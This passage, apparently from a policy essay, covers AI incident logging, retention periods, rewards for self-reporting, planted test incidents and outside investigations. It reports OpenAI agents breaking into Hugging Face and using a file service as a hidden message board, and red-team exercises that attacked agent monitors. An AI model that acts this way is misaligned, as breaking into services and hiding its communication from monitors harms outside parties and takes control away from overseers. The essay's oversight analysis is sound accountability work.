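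Microsoft also lacked some records. In September 2023 it said the hackers had probably found the key in a file created by a system crash in 2021, but acknowledged that it no longer had logs that could show the theft. The board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers got the key.

### Storage, security, secrets and privacy

Storing text is cheap. Anthropic's September search covered about 481 million transcripts. If each were 100 kilobytes and storage cost two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping them all would cost under $1,000 a month. Screenshots saved by agents take up far more space, and staff to organise, protect and search the logs can cost much more than the storage.

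Storing logs also creates a security risk. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries that included users' chats. A rule that makes every company store six months of conversations gives hackers more to steal from each company, and those with poor logging practices may also fail to protect their logs well.

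Companies also worry about trade secrets, since a competitor could use a model's full reasoning to help copy the model. This is a better argument for restricting who sees the logs than for not keeping them. The Product Liability Directive requires courts to protect confidential information, and Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators could examine sensitive systems on the company's premises.

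Privacy is the strongest objection. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act set their six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise", in particular by data-protection law. The two laws therefore refer to each other without clearly settling which logs a company must keep. A provider with a legal duty to keep logs can usually cite that duty as its ground for holding personal data. A company that runs an ordinary chatbot has no such duty under the AI Act and must show that its own safety reasons justify keeping people's conversations. Replacing names with codes helps, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify the people.

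Demands for records can become very broad. In May 2025 a US judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises. The general duty to preserve logs ended that September. The order did not cover customers with zero-retention contracts, who had the strongest privacy terms and therefore left the least evidence.

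### Short retention with an automatic hold

New cars in the EU already have event data recorders, which keep evidence of crashes without storing a full driving history. The recorder continually overwrites its last few seconds of speed and braking data. If the car crashes, it saves those seconds and the moments that follow, so investigators can find out what happened in a serious collision.

An AI company could do something similar by deleting conversations after 30 days unless an alert puts a hold on them. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that companies extend when an investigation needs it, and longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 was already close to this. The company kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules.

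A hold can save only what the company has not yet deleted, so the right period depends on how long incidents go unnoticed.

| Incident | Time from start to discovery | Start still in a 30-day log? | Start still in a six-month log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkOS break-in | 5 days | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange Online break-in | About a month | Barely, if at all | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents leaving messages in a file service | 3 months until OpenAI linked them to Hugging Face | No | Yes |
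| Anthropic's April incident | About 3 months | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's January incident | More than 6 months | No | No |
| First Google+ fault | About 3 years | No | No |

Keeping logs for six months would have preserved records of the start of four of these six incidents, while keeping them for 30 days would have done so for only one or two. The list leaves out incidents that nobody found, some of which may have gone undetected because the logs expired first.

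The company can also keep different records for different lengths of time. Alder might delete the text of conversations after 30 days but keep each document's code, owner and receiving account for a year. It could then still count all 412 misdirected documents by comparing owners with recipients, and write to the people concerned. It could identify the 61 that contained medical letters only if it had labelled them before deleting the text.

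The company could also keep a random 1% of conversations in full for a year. This sample would have less than a 2% chance of missing all 412 faulty replies, so the company could discover the fault and roughly estimate its size, but it could not notify most of the victims. If the fault affected only ten replies, the sample would miss them all about 90% of the time.

Automatic holds depend on alerts from the AI company's own monitoring, whereas a collision triggers a car's recorder whether or not the carmaker is paying attention. If Birch monitors badly, it gets few alerts, places few holds and deletes most of its evidence on schedule. A rule could add triggers that Birch does not control, such as a customer's complaint, a regulator's request or another company's disclosure of a similar fault. The hold should cover only the accounts and dates that might be involved, so that one complaint does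 not oblige Birch to store everyone's conversations indefinitely.

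## Rewarding detection and estimating what goes unseen

A company can keep all the logs the law requires and never search them for incidents. A regulator can make searching worthwhile by penalizing the company less for an incident it finds and reports than for one somebody else discovers.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the reduction needs to be. Suppose the fine for an incident is €10 million and the authority has a 30% chance of discovering it. A company that stays silent can expect to pay €3 million on average. If the authority accepts €3 million, or slightly less, from any company that reports itself, companies will report. An incident still costs them about €3 million, so they have as much reason as before to prevent one. The authority saves the cost of investigating companies that report themselves, and those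 companies avoid the risk of a €10 million fine.

This assumes companies already know what they have done. Birch doesn't know, and finding out would cost it money. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, study companies in that position. They describe how the brewer Coors paid for a review of its plant in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have known about without the review.

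As in Arlen's model of companies that monitor their employees, looking raises the chance that a regulator will learn of any harm the company leaves unrepaired. Pfaff and Sanchirico's example puts that chance at 30% for a company that has investigated and 15% for one that has not. If Birch has a fault that does €3 million of harm, it expects to pay these amounts:

| Fine if the authority finds the harm | Charge if Birch reports it | Birch never looks | Birch looks and stays silent | Birch looks and reports |
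|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10m | €3m | €1.5m | €3m | €3m |
| €20m | €3m | €3m | €6m | €3m |

With a €10 million fine, Birch gets the reduction that Kaplow and Shavell recommend, but looking still doubles its expected bill. Raising the fine to €20 million makes not knowing cost as much as reporting, so Birch no longer loses by looking. The reward therefore has to apply to looking as well as reporting.

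Cutting the charge for reporting to €1.5 million would also remove the extra cost of looking. But Birch would pay less than the harm it caused. If repairing the fault cost €2 million, Birch would pay the €1.5 million and leave the fault in place.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest two ways to reward companies for investigating without relying on what they choose to disclose. One is for the regulator to base the fine on how it found the harm. In their example, the regulator has a revealing internal document in 70% of the cases where it catches a company that investigated, and in 20% of the cases where it catches one that didn't. If it charges one and a third times the harm when it has such a document and eight times the harm when it doesn't, the expected fine equals the harm for both kinds of company. (The article gives the lower charge as one-third of the harm, but the sums only work with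 one and a third.) For an AI company, logs that helped the regulator would reduce the fine, although an eightfold charge could bankrupt a small firm.

Alternatively, the regulator could add a penalty for any harm that the company would have repaired had it known. Criminal law usually does the opposite, treating a knowing violation as worse. The penalty would suit a fault that takes an afternoon to fix but continues for months because nobody looked for it. The regulator would need a good estimate of repair costs.

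### Polluters who reported themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rewarded self-reporting under its Audit Policy since 1995. If a company finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it within 60 days, the agency waives the part of the fine based on how serious the violation was. It still collects any money the company saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

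*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Under the Clean Air Act, regulators inspected these facilities less afterwards, and the facilities' compliance improved. A later version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, also found fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but only facilities with clean past records showed these effects. Companies that disclose violations may already have been improving, so the policy may have caused only part of the improvement.

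What the companies disclosed is less impressive. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement:

| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Found by ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Share that concerned reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 in the agency's own proceedings, $527,236 in federal court |

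One EPA newsletter described 600 violations, of which 511 appear to have been failures by the telephone company GTE to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

Companies may have offered minor violations to distract the agency from major ones, a tactic that Pfaff and colleagues call a red herring. The terms of the policy could also explain the pattern. Reporting saves a company money only if the agency waives a percentage of the fine greater than the company's chance of escaping detection. A company with a 15% chance of getting caught therefore gains only if the agency waives more than 85%. The agency waived 98% of GTE's fine, because failing to file paperwork had saved the company little money. A factory that has avoided buying expensive filters would get a much smaller reduction. And since the policy excludes serious harm, some of the skew towards minor violations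 was inevitable. The data cannot show which explanation matters most.

A policy can be too generous. Guerrero and Innes compared US states' laws on self-audits between 1989 and 2003. Limited immunity from penalties and legal privilege for audit documents each tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it. This fits the example in which Birch pays too little to bother repairing its fault. Toffel and Short also review earlier research showing that companies mostly report when they fear getting caught, for example after a recent inspection, so rewards cannot replace enforcement.

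The penalty discount for self-reported AI incidents may have to be large to encourage monitoring. In an earlier example, close monitoring halved a company's incidents but raised its expected penalty from €0.5 million to €0.8 million, because the authorities learned of more of them. If the company reported those incidents itself, the charge for each would have to fall from €10 million to below €6.25 million before monitoring paid off, or below €2.5 million if monitoring cost €0.3 million a year. The regulator should apply this discount to the penalty without changing the severity rating.

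### Planting incidents to test the monitors

A regulator that wants to reward detection needs to measure a company's detection rate, which is the share of real incidents that the company's monitoring finds. Nobody can calculate this rate directly without knowing how many incidents the monitoring missed.

Testers can estimate the rate by planting incidents. They might set up fake customer accounts and make the assistant send one fake customer's letter to another, so that no real person comes to harm. They keep a list of what they planted and later count how many the company's staff found. Then:

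estimated real incidents = real incidents found ÷ share of planted incidents found

Suppose testers plant 200 incidents each at Alder and Birch:

| | Planted incidents found | Real incidents found | Estimated real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 180 of 200 (90%) | 36 | 40 |
| Birch | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30 | 50 |

Birch probably had more incidents than Alder, even though Alder's raw count is higher. The rough 95% ranges overlap (36 to 45 for Alder and 37 to 63 for Birch), so this ranking could be wrong. Planting more incidents would not reduce the uncertainty much, because most of it comes from the small number of real incidents.

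If the regulator uses the corrected figures, Birch gains nothing by weakening its monitors. If the weakened monitors detect half as many real incidents and half as many planted ones, the estimate stays at 50.

All this assumes that planted incidents are as easy to find as real ones. Suppose 100 of the incidents planted at Birch were obvious, such as a reply containing a card number, and 100 were subtle, such as a letter sent to someone with a similar name. Birch found 95 of the obvious ones and 25 of the subtle ones. If 19 of the 30 real incidents it found were obvious and 11 were subtle, the better estimate is 20 obvious incidents and 44 subtle ones, for a total of 64 instead of 50.

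Sorting incidents this way helps only with kinds testers thought of. Before 2026, few testers would have planted an agent that used a file service as a message board. If monitors never catch a certain kind of incident, the count of real incidents includes none of that kind, and dividing the count by a detection rate can't account for them. Estimates from planted tests will therefore often be too low.

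Estimated miss rates can also be too high if the testers try hard to fool the monitors. METR lists two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, the second with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both found new weaknesses. Such tests are valuable, but a monitor that misses most expert attacks may still catch most ordinary accidents.

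A company could cheat by teaching its software to recognise the planted cases. If Birch found all 200 but still only 30 real incidents, its estimate would fall from 50 to 30. Outsiders should therefore choose the cases, vary them and spread them over the year without warning. Someone must also confirm that the incidents a company counts are genuine, because a monitor that flags every conversation would find every planted case.

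A second set of records can help show what the first one missed. For their outside review of the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) took 100 random messages from the agents' main message board and searched the transcripts OpenAI had supplied for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. This figure measures how complete the transcripts were, not how well OpenAI's monitors worked. It also leaves out activity missing from both sources, and the reviewers found that agents had communicated elsewhere too. Birch could test its monitors in a similar way by checking what share of customer-reported incidents they had already found.

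### What outside investigators can see

Detection rates and incident counts are more believable when someone outside the company can check them. What that person can check depends on the terms of access. The Hugging Face review involved three people, and OpenAI set most of its terms:

| Term | What OpenAI allowed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | The reviewers could not examine the earlier warning signs or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems |
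| Subject | The agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes | They could not assess how well OpenAI had investigated |
| Time on site | Two days at first, later extended to six | They left most of the analysis to an OpenAI model, which made errors that they did not notice for some time |
| Records | About 285 transcripts at first, about 1,300 by the end | Their understanding of events changed greatly on the last visit |
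| Models | No access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents | They could not rerun it to see what it would do in similar situations |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information, and allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning | Readers see paraphrases of some of the evidence |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The reviewers' report gives a longer period but adds that nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later.

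The change Jackson and Ford report from the last visit is good evidence that access affects conclusions. OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The later set came from a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. If the review had ended after the planned two days, the reviewers would have published a different account in good faith.

OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visits and supplying more data when the reviewers pointed out gaps. The reviewers took no payment for the assessment and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also admit that they worried "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but reviewers who need an invitation to the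 next investigation have a reason to soften their criticism.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This could take weeks or months. With a legal right of access, investigators would also not need to be invited. Arnold and Llerena, in an article quoted by Common Dreams, argue that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident, and call for a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. Such a body would have had many records to examine at OpenAI. It could also compel testimony at Birch, but could not obtain logs that were never kept.

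### Whistleblowers and auditors

Employees can sometimes fill that gap. An engineer at Birch may not know how many letters went astray, but she may know that a manager turned off detailed logging after a lawyer's warning. A protected channel to the regulator could bring out such evidence, which outsiders would struggle to find. California's frontier AI law protects certain employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel.

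However, whistleblowing raises the chance that the authorities will learn what a company's own investigation found. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, this risk discourages companies from investigating. Protection for whistleblowers therefore works better alongside higher penalties for companies that did not investigate.

Audits can take place without an employee coming forward or an incident being known. Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits reveal about unseen incidents will depend on what the auditors do. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own written framework could approve very thin monitoring if the framework promises nothing more. If auditors planted test incidents,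 they could report the share that the company detected.

Insurers could also push companies to keep records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A company with no logs would find that report hard to write and could lose its payout.

### How to read a public count

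According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), nobody has an independent way to tell an AI company with excellent safety practices from one with mediocre ones. Incident counts do not provide one, because a high count can result from careful monitoring, as it did at the hospitals that scanned more patients for clots, or from heavy use. Trout and colleagues therefore compare an index of incidents with an index of usage, and discuss the biases in both.

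Changes over time are just as easy to misread. Suppose Alder installs better monitors, its detection rate rises from 40% to 80%, and the number of incidents it finds rises from 40 to 60. Someone who looked only at the count would see a 50% increase, although the estimated total fell by a quarter, from 100 to 75.

Alder could run the old monitors alongside the new ones for a few months and publish what each found. If the old monitors find fewer incidents than they did last year, real incidents have probably become rarer. Alder could also run the new monitors over last year's logs, if it still has them. Without either comparison, a reader should treat the first count after a change in monitoring as the start of a new series. Comparisons between companies are most reliable for harms that become known whatever the company records, such as deaths on public roads.

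A count of zero needs the most careful interpretation. If Birch's monitors catch only 6% of incidents, there is about a 5% chance that they would miss all of 48 incidents, so a count of zero does not rule out dozens. If Alder's monitors catch 90%, the chance that they would miss both of two incidents is only 1%.
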